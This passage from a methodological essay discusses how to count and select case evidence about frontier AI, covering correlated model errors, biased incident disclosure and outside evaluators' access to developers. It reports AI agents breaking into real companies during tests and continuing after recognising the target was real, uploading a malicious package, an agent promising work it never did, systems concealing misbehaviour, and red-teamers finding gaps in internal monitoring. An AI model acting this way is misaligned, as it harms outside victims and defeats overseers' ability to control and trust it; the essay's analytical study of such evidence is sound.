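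The AI reviewer, a sub-agent, never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether it recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper. They could easily find out with a similar test, by giving it the two human-written papers to review.

Two cases are also too few to rule out a technical explanation. The OpenClaw bug forced 14 resets in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time. Kirgis and colleagues argue that this made little difference, because the final papers were of similar quality. The run with more resets scored one point lower, but a gap that small means very little when the questions and graders differ, so the comparison can't show whether the resets did harm.

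The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. One member of the core team, Stephan Rabanser, was also a co-author of the TabPFN paper. The team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. These biases probably didn't decide the verdicts, since the main flaws are serious and readers can check many of them. They matter more for the explanation of the failures, which depends on how the team read the logs. The co-authors themselves disagree about whether to call the problem a lack of creativity or a tendency to get locked into an early belief. The instructions may also have pushed the agents towards negative results, because the agents had to produce a paper and couldn't report that they had nothing worth publishing.

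### A check run that changed two things

Many of the collaborators suspected that a better scaffold might help. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated the TabPFN experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's own agent software, under the same limits on time and model fees. They report that nearly all the failure modes recurred. The agent ran experiments too small to support conclusions, made no novel contribution, and produced a draft with badly formatted figures.

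| | OpenClaw | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | Rejected, 1/6 | No run reported |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | No run reported | Similar failures, no author score |

The check makes it less likely that the failure was specific to Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw. It can't separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold, because both changed at once. GPT-5.6 Sol might be the better researcher but have been held back by the Codex set-up, which the team spent less time refining. Running Opus 4.8 in Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenClaw, preferably several times each, would help separate the two effects. The Personas question has had no such check.

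The Opus agents in the main runs left most of their money unspent, whereas the GPT-5.6 Sol agent in the check run used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining. Kirgis and colleagues treat both as poor management of resources, which is fair as a broad description. But they had explained the underspending by suggesting that agents don't realise how much they can do in a few hours, and that wouldn't predict an agent that spends everything too soon. A broad enough concept can make opposite behaviours count as a replication, which is the risk Eisenhardt's remark about abstraction points to.

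The agents also differed in how they explored. The Opus agents committed to an approach too early, while the GPT-5.6 Sol agent seems to have committed too late. It spent most of its time trying different hypotheses and began to scale one up only after using most of its budget. It also found and used the kind of real-world dataset that the Opus agents had mostly neglected. The evidence that these agents couldn't produce a publishable paper on this question therefore held up better than the explanation of why.

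Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers, better scaffolds and newer models, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5. More papers would give a tighter estimate of how often agents succeed. To also test their explanation of the failures, they would need to define each failure mode precisely and state which runs should not show it before reading the new logs.

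## When the cases are not independent of one another

In 1888, the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented data on marriage and descent customs in about 350 societies. Some customs tended to occur together, and he took this as evidence that societies develop through similar stages. Francis Galton, who was in the audience, objected that the societies might have borrowed the customs from one another or inherited them from a common ancestor. If twenty neighbouring peoples copied a custom from the same source, they provide only one test of what causes it. Anthropologists call this *Galton's problem*.

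Case studies of frontier AI have the same problem. The two research agents whose papers were rejected both ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, so a single weakness in the model or the scaffold could explain both failures.

George Murdock, another anthropologist, tried to reduce the problem by dividing about 1,200 peoples into roughly 200 groups of closely related cultures and choosing one from each. An AI researcher could similarly pick one model from each company, but company names don't reliably show which models are related.

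### How AI cases come to be related

| Route | What links the cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Developers build several products from one trained network | A text model and an image-reading model built on it |
| Training data | Developers train on overlapping parts of the public internet | Two models repeat the same popular misconception |
| Distillation | A developer trains one model on another's outputs | A small model copies a large one's mistakes |
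| Scaffold | The same software handles memory and tools | The OpenClaw bug that reset both research agents |
| Benchmark | Agents face the same faulty tasks | The impossible tasks in ExploitGym |
| Outside tester | One firm builds tests for several developers | The break-ins during Irregular's tests, described below |
| Communication | Agents read each other's messages or reuse each other's work | The message board in the Hugging Face attack |

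*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI models to check software that other models wrote, argues that different vendor names are weak evidence of independence because the first three routes and shared test suites connect models from different companies. Some links may also be secret. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. A study that sampled by company would have counted them as two cases.

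### The effective number of cases

Suppose a researcher measures the same thing in n cases, each measurement has variance σ², and every pair of cases has correlation r. The variance of the average combines n variances with n(n − 1) covariances of rσ² each:

Var(average) = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

The average of m independent cases has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the *effective number of cases*:

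m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Survey statisticians call the quantity 1 + (n − 1)r the *design effect*, after Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys that sample people in clusters. Ten models with r = 0.6 count as 10/6.4, or about 1.6 independent models. As n grows, this count approaches 1/r, so no number of such models can count as more than about 1.7 independent ones.

| Correlation r | 2 cases | 5 cases | 10 cases | 100 cases | Limit (1/r) |
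|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The formula applies to averages, such as a failure rate. It doesn't weaken a proof that something is possible, because one published app is enough to show that an agent can publish one, even if the other cases involve closely related agents.

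A record without failures is weaker evidence of a low failure rate when the runs are not independent. Thirty independent runs without a failure put the failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence. But testers often write many prompts from a few templates, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out. If the thirty runs use three templates, with ten runs each, and the correlation between runs from the same template is 0.5, they provide about as much information as 5.5 independent runs, and the bound rises to roughly 42%. This figure is approximate because the design effect used to calculate it corrects a variance, and a bound on a rare event depends on more than the variance. The paper recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate differ between templates.

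### Why r belongs to an outcome

The correlation between two models, r, depends on the outcome being measured. Two models built on the same base may share nearly all their factual errors but differ in how often they comply with hacking requests, because their developers trained them separately to refuse. The researcher therefore has to estimate r for the outcome in question by measuring the cases on several of the same tasks. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) defines r in the usual way for clustered data, as the variance between clusters divided by the total variance.

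Even for one outcome, r depends on what the researcher wants to generalise about. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions whose answers can only be estimated. When a model answered the same question repeatedly, its errors varied almost independently around its typical error on that question, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. Across questions, two answers from the same model to the same question had a correlation of 0.906, because both included that typical error. If the researcher wants to know how a model tends to answer one question, thirty answers therefore count as thirty observations. For getting closer to the truth across many questions, they are worth about 1.1 answers, and averaging them reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%.

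Researchers can rarely estimate r from incidents. If three companies each report one incident, for example, there is not enough data to do it. Researchers can still report a range. Three cases count as 3 independent cases if r is 0, about 1.9 if it is 0.3, and about 1.4 if it is 0.6.

### How alike are the errors of different models?

Of these studies, the one by Kim and colleagues covers the most models. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on a Stanford leaderboard called HELM, and 20 models' ratings of 1,800 résumé-job pairs. When two models were both wrong on HELM, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, which usually have more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

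These agreement rates aren't correlations, so they can't be used in the formula for r. Comparing them with a random baseline also overstates how alike the models are, because some wrong answers attract almost anyone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, often an attractive one. A majority vote of its 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

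Kim and colleagues also used regression to look for the sources of agreement between models. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a company added about 7 percentage points to the agreement rate, and sharing a base architecture added about 8. But pairs of models with average accuracy and neither of these in common still agreed about 40% of the time. Most of the excess over chance therefore occurs without a shared company or architecture, and sampling one model per company would not remove it.

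More accurate models shared more of their errors. A raw overlap in right and wrong answers can't establish this by itself, since two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore built a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone:

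similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

It also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. On this measure, too, more capable models made more similar mistakes. The same researchers had nine models judge the answers of 39 models and found that judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. An AI grader is therefore not fully independent of the cases it grades, which is another reason to be cautious about using GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts of agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol.

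Several newer studies report correlations that can be used in the formula. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured forecasting errors. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) asked models to rate the same items ten times.

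| Study | Cases | r | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30 answers from one model | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30 answers from different models | 0.59 | 1.65 |
| *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error* | 10 ratings from one model | 0.50–0.93 | 1.1–1.8 |
| *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture* | 10 forecasters running on one model | 0.68 | 1.4 |
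| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 forecasters from different companies | 0.74–0.82 | 1.1–1.2 (by the formula) |
| Kohli | 9 judges from seven families | 0.33–0.39 | 2.2–2.5 |

The value of r also varies with the task. Kohli's nine judge models had r = 0.39 on one set of sentences and 0.33 on another. Her equivalent figure for human annotators was between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, so the models' low vote figures aren't simply a result of everyone finding the same items hard.

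The forecasting correlations need more caution, because a forecast error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two people who always say 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had never met. The high correlations among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini therefore make the models look more alike than they are.

Studies disagree about whether models from the same company make more correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a mean error correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and an open one was 0.07. Fortuna and Bertalanič likewise couldn't distinguish pairs of models in the same family from other pairs, whereas Kim and colleagues found a small company effect in a much larger set. On this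 evidence, a researcher who wants an independent second case gains more from a model of a different capability level than from a rival company's flagship, although a weaker model may be outside the population of interest.

None of these correlations was measured in agents deleting databases or leaving a test environment, and none identifies a cause. Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that shared training text, features of the questions and mistakes in the answer key could all produce correlated errors, although an audit suggested that the answer key accounted for little of the correlation.

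### When one case changes another

Shared ancestry makes cases alike even if they never come into contact. *Interference* occurs when one case changes what happens in another. For example, agents in UK AISI's test used a login credential that another agent had left in public.

Interference between cases can bias a comparison as well as make it less precise. Suppose testers warn half of a group of agents not to attack outside systems, and the true attack rates are 20% with the warning and 60% without it. If the warned agents pass the warning on to half of the others through a shared message board, the rate in the unwarned group falls to 40%. The warning then appears to prevent 20 attacks per hundred agents when it prevents 40. Adding more agents to the same message board wouldn't correct this bias.

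The usual remedy is to put agents into separate groups that can't communicate with each other, randomly choose which groups to warn, and treat each group as the unit of analysis.

Contact between agents can also produce agreement that a researcher could mistake for independent confirmation. Fortuna and Bertalanič had teams of agents answer alone, then revise twice after seeing their teammates' answers. The spread within teams fell by 93%, but the error that teammates shared hardly changed. Agents that revised without seeing anyone else's answers improved at least as much. When agents agree after communicating, the researcher should look at what each one wrote before they communicated.

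### Eight cases from one agent

*M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026) adapts the format of medical case reports to AI behaviour and presents 20 cases. The abstract describes eight of them as field observations of "deployed agents". All eight concern the same agent, Hazel_OC, which reported on its own behaviour on Moltbook, a social platform.

The concentration matters for Jeong's classification of disorders. Five of the seven conditions in the largest category, which he traces to training on human ratings, come from Hazel_OC. According to its reports, the agent never asked for clarification, finished tasks it should have abandoned, and promised work it didn't do. Training might explain these behaviors, but so might the agent's particular instructions or memory, which the five cases share. Two of the collection's cases include the same measurement, a "half-life" of 4.7 turns for how quickly the agent's confidence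 stopped matching its knowledge.

Another of the eight cases describes Hazel_OC rewriting its own instructions in response to approval scores on the platform. This is a reason to doubt the other cases, because if the audience could influence the agent's instructions, it may also have influenced which faults the agent reported.

If r among the eight were 0.6, which is only a guess, they would count as about 1.5 cases, and the whole collection as at most 13.5. The other twelve aren't fully independent either, as eight of them come from three experimental platforms and some models appear more than once. Treating the cases as independent does little harm to Jeong's main aim of showing that the report format works. He rates all the Hazel_OC cases at the lowest of his four levels of evidence and calls the classification a working hypothesis. But it would mislead a reader who took the size of the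 largest category as evidence of how common these faults are.

### Four companies and one tester

Anthropic disclosed its first three break-ins on 30 July 2026. On 4 August, OpenAI reported a break-in that ComplexDiscovery distinguishes from the Hugging Face attack, and Meta disclosed one the next day. In September, Google confirmed that a Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. Someone counting these disclosures might have concluded that four developers had independently lost control of their models.

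All of these incidents happened in tests run by the contractor Irregular. Its spokesperson described Meta's case as the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* quotes a similar statement about Google. Constantin (2026) described them as "One incident, four announcements" in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*.

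Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario. Irregular's engineers had invented a name for a simulated company, and their checks missed that it matched a real domain. Because the test environment had internet access, some models attacked the real company. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations.

"One incident" may be too low a count, though. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, and only one featured the company with the unlucky name. In another, the model uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. The incidents did share a tester and unintended internet access. Irregular also has a commercial interest in a low count, since one mistake looks better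 than three, and the developers benefit if readers blame the supplier.

If the claim is about how isolated tests come to be connected to the internet, the unit is the testing firm, and the disclosures count as roughly one case. Finding out whether the problem is common would require looking at other testing firms.

There are more cases for a claim about what models do once they reach a real target, and the shared set-up makes them easier to compare. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company that shared the fictional target's name in four runs, and carried on in all four after recognising that the system was real. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google's test also used a fictional company with a real namesake, and Google says its model stopped in all three of its break-ins. If the scenario was the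 same, as Irregular's account suggests, the difference in behaviour is unlikely to come from the target.

A difference between cases could still come from the prompts or from luck. Anthropic warned that its own three incidents were not a controlled comparison, and its later work supports that warning. An internal research model had stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, but when Anthropic restarted the model from points in the transcript, it continued the attack most of the time.

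### Related cases as matched comparisons

Discounting every related case would throw away some of the best evidence about causes. For the difference between two cases, correlation has the opposite effect to the one it has on an average:

Var(A − B) = σ² + σ² − 2rσ² = 2σ²(1 − r)

With r = 0.6, the difference between the two cases has a variance of 0.8σ², compared with 2σ² for two unrelated cases. One related pair estimates the difference as precisely as 2.5 unrelated pairs, or ten if r = 0.9, because whatever the two cases have in common cancels out. Most-similar designs rely on the same principle, but researchers who build the cases themselves can make them much more alike than any two firms or countries are.

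Two checkpoints from before and after one training change, for example, share nearly all their data and the same architecture, so a difference in behaviour probably comes from what happened in between. However, the later checkpoint has also had more training. A better comparison trains two copies of the earlier checkpoint for equally long and applies the change to only one. Because training involves chance, it would be better still to train several copies with the change and several without.

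In Anthropic's later assessment, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time in a simulated version of one of the incidents, while its successor Mythos 5.1 and another newer model, Opus 5, took harmful actions about 30% of the time. This is good evidence that the newer models behave better in that simulation, but it doesn't show why, since Anthropic may have changed many things between the models. In a tighter comparison, Anthropic added more alignment exercises to a model's training and found less *biased reasoning*, its term for interpreting evidence in ways that justify carrying on. This supports Anthropic's guess that such exercises explain part of the improvement.

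Jeong's best case works the same way. Two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 played ten matches of a game in which each player repeatedly chooses to cooperate or betray the other. Without special instructions, both copies cooperated in about 95% of rounds. When one copy was told to be aggressive and the other to defend itself, cooperation fell to about 20%. Using two copies of one model is a strength for this question, because the trained network was identical in both conditions and so the instructions almost certainly caused the drop.

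A matched comparison can still provide only one case to generalise from. Jeong found that competitive instructions had a much weaker effect in chess, and that when Llama 3.1 8B played without those instructions, both players cooperated in only 53% of rounds. To learn whether a training change works on models in general, a researcher would need to make the same change to several base models and treat each before-and-after pair as one case. Jeong plans a similar comparison of models before and after training on human ratings.

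### When the relationship is part of the population

Sometimes the cases are related in the population as well as in the sample. Suppose 70% of firms' coding agents run on one model. A researcher estimating how often such firms lose data should let that model make up 70% of the sample. Picking one firm per model, as Murdock picked one people per group, would give rare models far too much weight. The estimate from the proportional sample would describe this year's firms well, but it could change abruptly when the popular model's developer releases an update.

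The right treatment of a shared tester likewise depends on the claim.

| Claim | The shared tester is | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated tests often get connected to the internet by mistake | A nuisance | Testing firms |
| One model is more likely than another to stop at a real target | A control | Runs of each model on the same scenario |
| A given share of developers' outside cyber tests in 2026 had unintended internet access | Part of the population | All the tests, including however many Irregular ran |

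In some studies, the correlation between cases is the finding. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably weak candidates whom any competent recruiter would reject, so shared error explains only part of the gap. But a researcher who removed related models from the simulation would have missed the problem.

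The average correlation between models' errors can also badly understate how often all the models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models whose errors had a mean correlation of 0.46. A standard statistical model with that correlation predicted that all 15 would be wrong on about 0.1% of questions, but they were all wrong on 16 of 480 (3.3%). The gap remained with only one model per company. For a hospital that uses several models to check each other, the rate of joint failure matters more than the effective number of cases and has to be measured directly.

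## How developers' control of access decides which cases can be studied

In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, he called the Hugging Face attack just one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" at the company. This is an allegation in a lawsuit, but if the count is even roughly right, the incident outsiders know best was one of dozens, and they had no say in which one they got to examine.

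Textbooks on case selection assume that the researcher picks the case. With frontier AI, most of the picking happens before the researcher arrives.

### From an event to a published case

An event at a developer has to pass six filters before the public can read about it as a case. Each filter lets some kinds of event through more easily than others.

| Filter | What has to happen | What gets through more easily |
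|---|---|---|
| Detection | A person or a monitoring program notices the event | Clumsy or damaging behaviour, rather than behaviour the agent conceals |
| Internal record | Staff log the event and keep the transcripts | Events that fit the firm's existing categories |
| Disclosure | The firm tells the public | Events with an outside victim, who might speak first |
| Admission | The firm lets outsiders investigate | Events that are already public, and questions the firm is comfortable with |
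| Choice of data | Somebody selects models, dates and transcripts | Whatever matches the search terms and dates |
| Redaction | The firm removes confidential details | Findings that need no trade secrets to support them |

Developers' detection of failures is weaker than one might expect. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reports that, during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, staff saw failures that the company's existing pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and added monitoring that follows a whole run. Some earlier failures of this kind may have gone unnoticed. An October 2026 entry in METR's list of publications describes how a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done much the same at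 Anthropic in March, with a similar result. Outsiders can't tell which firm's monitoring is weaker. METR also warns that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, which would make the known incidents less and less typical.

Firms' internal records depend on practices they adopted for reasons other than research. OpenAI erased its agents' early messages when it replaced a system, and Anthropic's first search for break-ins missed a set of transcripts. One firm may also log an event as an incident when another would treat it as an ordinary bug.

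Disclosures tend to come in clusters. ITPro reports that the news about Hugging Face prompted a wave of admissions of similar failures, including one involving an Australian government website. Firms presumably find it easier to admit a failure when a rival has just done so. A rise in disclosed incidents over a few months is therefore poor evidence that incidents became more common.

Outsiders can study a developer from the inside only if the developer lets them in. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the group's past assessments. Of fifteen between March 2023 and September 2026, twelve were partnerships with the developer, all concerning models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three had no company involvement and concerned models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose Chinese developers publish the trained networks for anyone to download. Any generalisation from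 this list to "frontier developers" would rest on two companies that cooperated and two whose models could be assessed without their cooperation.

Outsiders who are given access may still receive data from the wrong stage of development. Until recently, they often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the failures behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier. Tests of the final checkpoint also reveal little about a company's monitoring or its response to warning signs, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. This biases the evidence towards the version of a model on which the developer has done the most safety work.

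Redaction can affect a report's evidence more than its findings. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published post. Readers of such a post can't know whether a detail was left out because it was unimportant, secret or embarrassing.

### Sixteen incidents against two

Detection and disclosure each limit which incidents researchers can study, and their effects multiply. Suppose developers A and B each have 40 incidents in a year and detect half of them. If A discloses 80% of the incidents it detects and B discloses 10%, researchers can study 16 of A's incidents and 2 of B's.

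incidents seen = all incidents × share detected × share disclosed

A: 40 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 16

B: 40 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 2

Outsiders see 16 incidents at company A and 2 at the other company. They might conclude that A's models are eight times as dangerous, though the two companies' actual incident records are identical.

Comparisons over time are misleading in the same way. If A improves its monitoring and detects 90% of its incidents, the public count rises from 16 to about 29, even though its models haven't changed. The press would probably report that the company is losing control.

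The filters also distort what kind of incident each company seems to have. Suppose two of the 20 incidents detected at each company harmed people outside it. B discloses only those two, because the victims know about them anyway. A discloses its two and 14 others. In the public record, every incident at B harmed an outsider, compared with one in eight at A. A researcher comparing the files might try to explain why failures at B are rare but severe, when both companies detected the same number of incidents and the same number that harmed outsiders.

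The researcher needs to know how many incidents each company detected and needs a way to estimate how many it missed. Reading the 18 disclosed cases more closely wouldn't provide either.

### Selection on the outcome

Choosing cases because something happened in them is called *selection on the outcome*, or on the dependent variable. The political scientist Barbara Geddes published the classic critique in 1990, *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*. Scholars had studied a few developing countries that grew unusually fast, such as Taiwan and South Korea, noticed that their governments kept trade unions weak, and inferred that repressing labour helped economies grow. Geddes looked at a much wider set of developing countries and found that many slow-growing ones had repressed labour too. Across the whole set, she found little relationship between repression and growth.

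Researchers also can't tell from a collection of incidents alone what makes incidents more likely, because it leaves out the uneventful runs. If 80% of a developer's known incidents happened while no human was watching the agent, that would be evidence for supervision only if fewer than 80% of the uneventful runs were also unwatched.

| Share of all runs with nobody watching | Incident rate in unwatched runs, compared with watched ones |
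|---|---|
| 20% | 16 times as high |
| 80% | The same |
| 95% | About a fifth as high |

The incident files are identical in all three rows, and no amount of close reading can tell a researcher which row is true.

Outsiders therefore need comparable runs in which nothing went wrong and a count of all runs, but they rarely get either. Staff have no reason to write up an uneventful run, and many of those runs contain customers' private data. The count is sensitive because it partly reveals how much computing power a company has. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing and training details as examples of information that is too commercially sensitive to publish.

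The *case-control study*, a method from epidemiology, offers a partial solution. For each incident, the researcher picks a few uneventful runs of the same model on similar tasks in the same week, then compares how often the suspected cause was present in each group. A study of 20 incidents with four uneventful runs for each would need 100 transcripts. The method can estimate how much more likely incidents are when the cause is present, provided the researcher picks the uneventful runs without regard to that cause. It can't show how common incidents are, but researchers and developers could find it easier to agree on such a study because the developer wouldn't have to reveal how many runs it carries out.

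Selecting cases by their outcome does no harm for some purposes. Geddes accepted that studies that do this are good for working out how something comes about and for suggesting causes, but objected to testing those causes on the same cases. Such studies can also refute claims about what an incident requires, such as the claim that agents attack outsiders only when a test mistakenly has open internet access.

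### The deals of late 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access". But in early negotiations both companies sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to an October Reuters report carried by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

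METR said that month that it wanted private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. For assessments of unreleased models, Mother Jones quotes it as asking for access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". That would include the training code and the company's simulation tools. METR's alignment proposal was for a broad survey of misbehaviour, rather than a check on one model, to find out the worst things a developer's agents might plausibly do.

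Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started to give METR employee-like access. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, NDTV reports. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a summary of a TechCrunch article, Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

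OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that it had signed agreements with four assessors. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi quotes the terms for each at length. Two of the assessors have also published their own accounts, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

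| Arrangement | Subject | Notable condition |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can't veto the findings |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in one training run, OpenAI's largest using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with limits on using what staff tell them |
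| Transluce at OpenAI | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six weeks, with no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce gives the most candid account of its limits and says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. From early December, its staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also review selected tests, the company's written safety arguments, and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. OpenAI must approve each team member, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce takes no payment, keeps editorial control, and will give an unredacted version to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

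Apollo Research plans two reports. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The assessors can publish useful information from an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, they can say so.

The terms also vary within Anthropic, which is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is currently in this tier and is reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, and METR is in the highest tier. The description "Anthropic admits outside evaluators" therefore fits both SecureBio and METR, even though only SecureBio needs the company's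 permission to publish.

### Why unequal terms weaken comparisons

METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but its scope is far wider at Anthropic, which makes its findings at the two companies hard to compare. Suppose each company's models seriously misbehave 30 times in a year, and six of those episodes occur in its largest training run. If METR found everything within its reach, it would report all 30 at Anthropic but only the six from the largest training run at OpenAI.

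A fair comparison would use only what METR could see at both companies, here the six episodes in each company's largest run. This would discard most of the Anthropic evidence. It would also work only if METR records where each episode occurred and Anthropic's largest run resembles OpenAI's.

The length of access also matters. An assessor with a 5% chance each week of finding any given problem would find about 26% of the problems in six weeks (1 − 0.95⁶) and about 58% in four months. Finding few problems in a short engagement is therefore weak evidence that the system has few.

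The restriction on internal-only models could hide the most important cases. Under terms like Transluce's, results on a model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack would reach the board's committee but not the public. The same discovery at a company without such a restriction could be published, and readers would think that only that company had the problem.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) already offers a better basis for comparison. METR assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise, so all four companies had the same assessor and the same month-long window. This is much closer to Yin's multiple-case design than the autumn deals are, though it leaves out any developer that didn't take part.

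### The critics and the companies

Critics of OpenAI's programme say it falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors work within very narrow scopes and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research's assessors may talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing".

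Her point about Slack is particularly important for case studies of the developer itself. For example, messages that staff wrote in the week OpenAI restarted its evaluations would be better evidence of why it restarted them than interviews months later, when everyone knows the outcome.

Mowshowitz quotes harsher criticism from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. They say the new structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access and asking his colleagues why they were having those conversations, given Altman's promise. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may discourage other employees from talking to assessors. Mowshowitz also notes that none of the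 four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

OpenAI replies that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Anthropic says it keeps some details from the public because they could help malicious actors or competitors. According to Reuters' sources, however, the details a company most wants to protect may be the ones an assessor needs to judge a risk. Privacy is also a fair concern, since staff use internal chat to discuss their health and complain about their managers.

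Some evidence supports the security argument that secrets can leak from every additional organisation with deep access. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys, which gave access to public models, and had later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality for the information it holds, the strictest of which keeps information from most of its own staff.

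But these are mainly reasons to control what information leaves the company, and weaker reasons to control what assessors see on site, using company computers and under a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic faces similar attackers and competitors but has given METR much wider access than any of OpenAI's assessors appear to have. OpenAI can fairly say that its agreements are pilots and that it started with four assessors at once.

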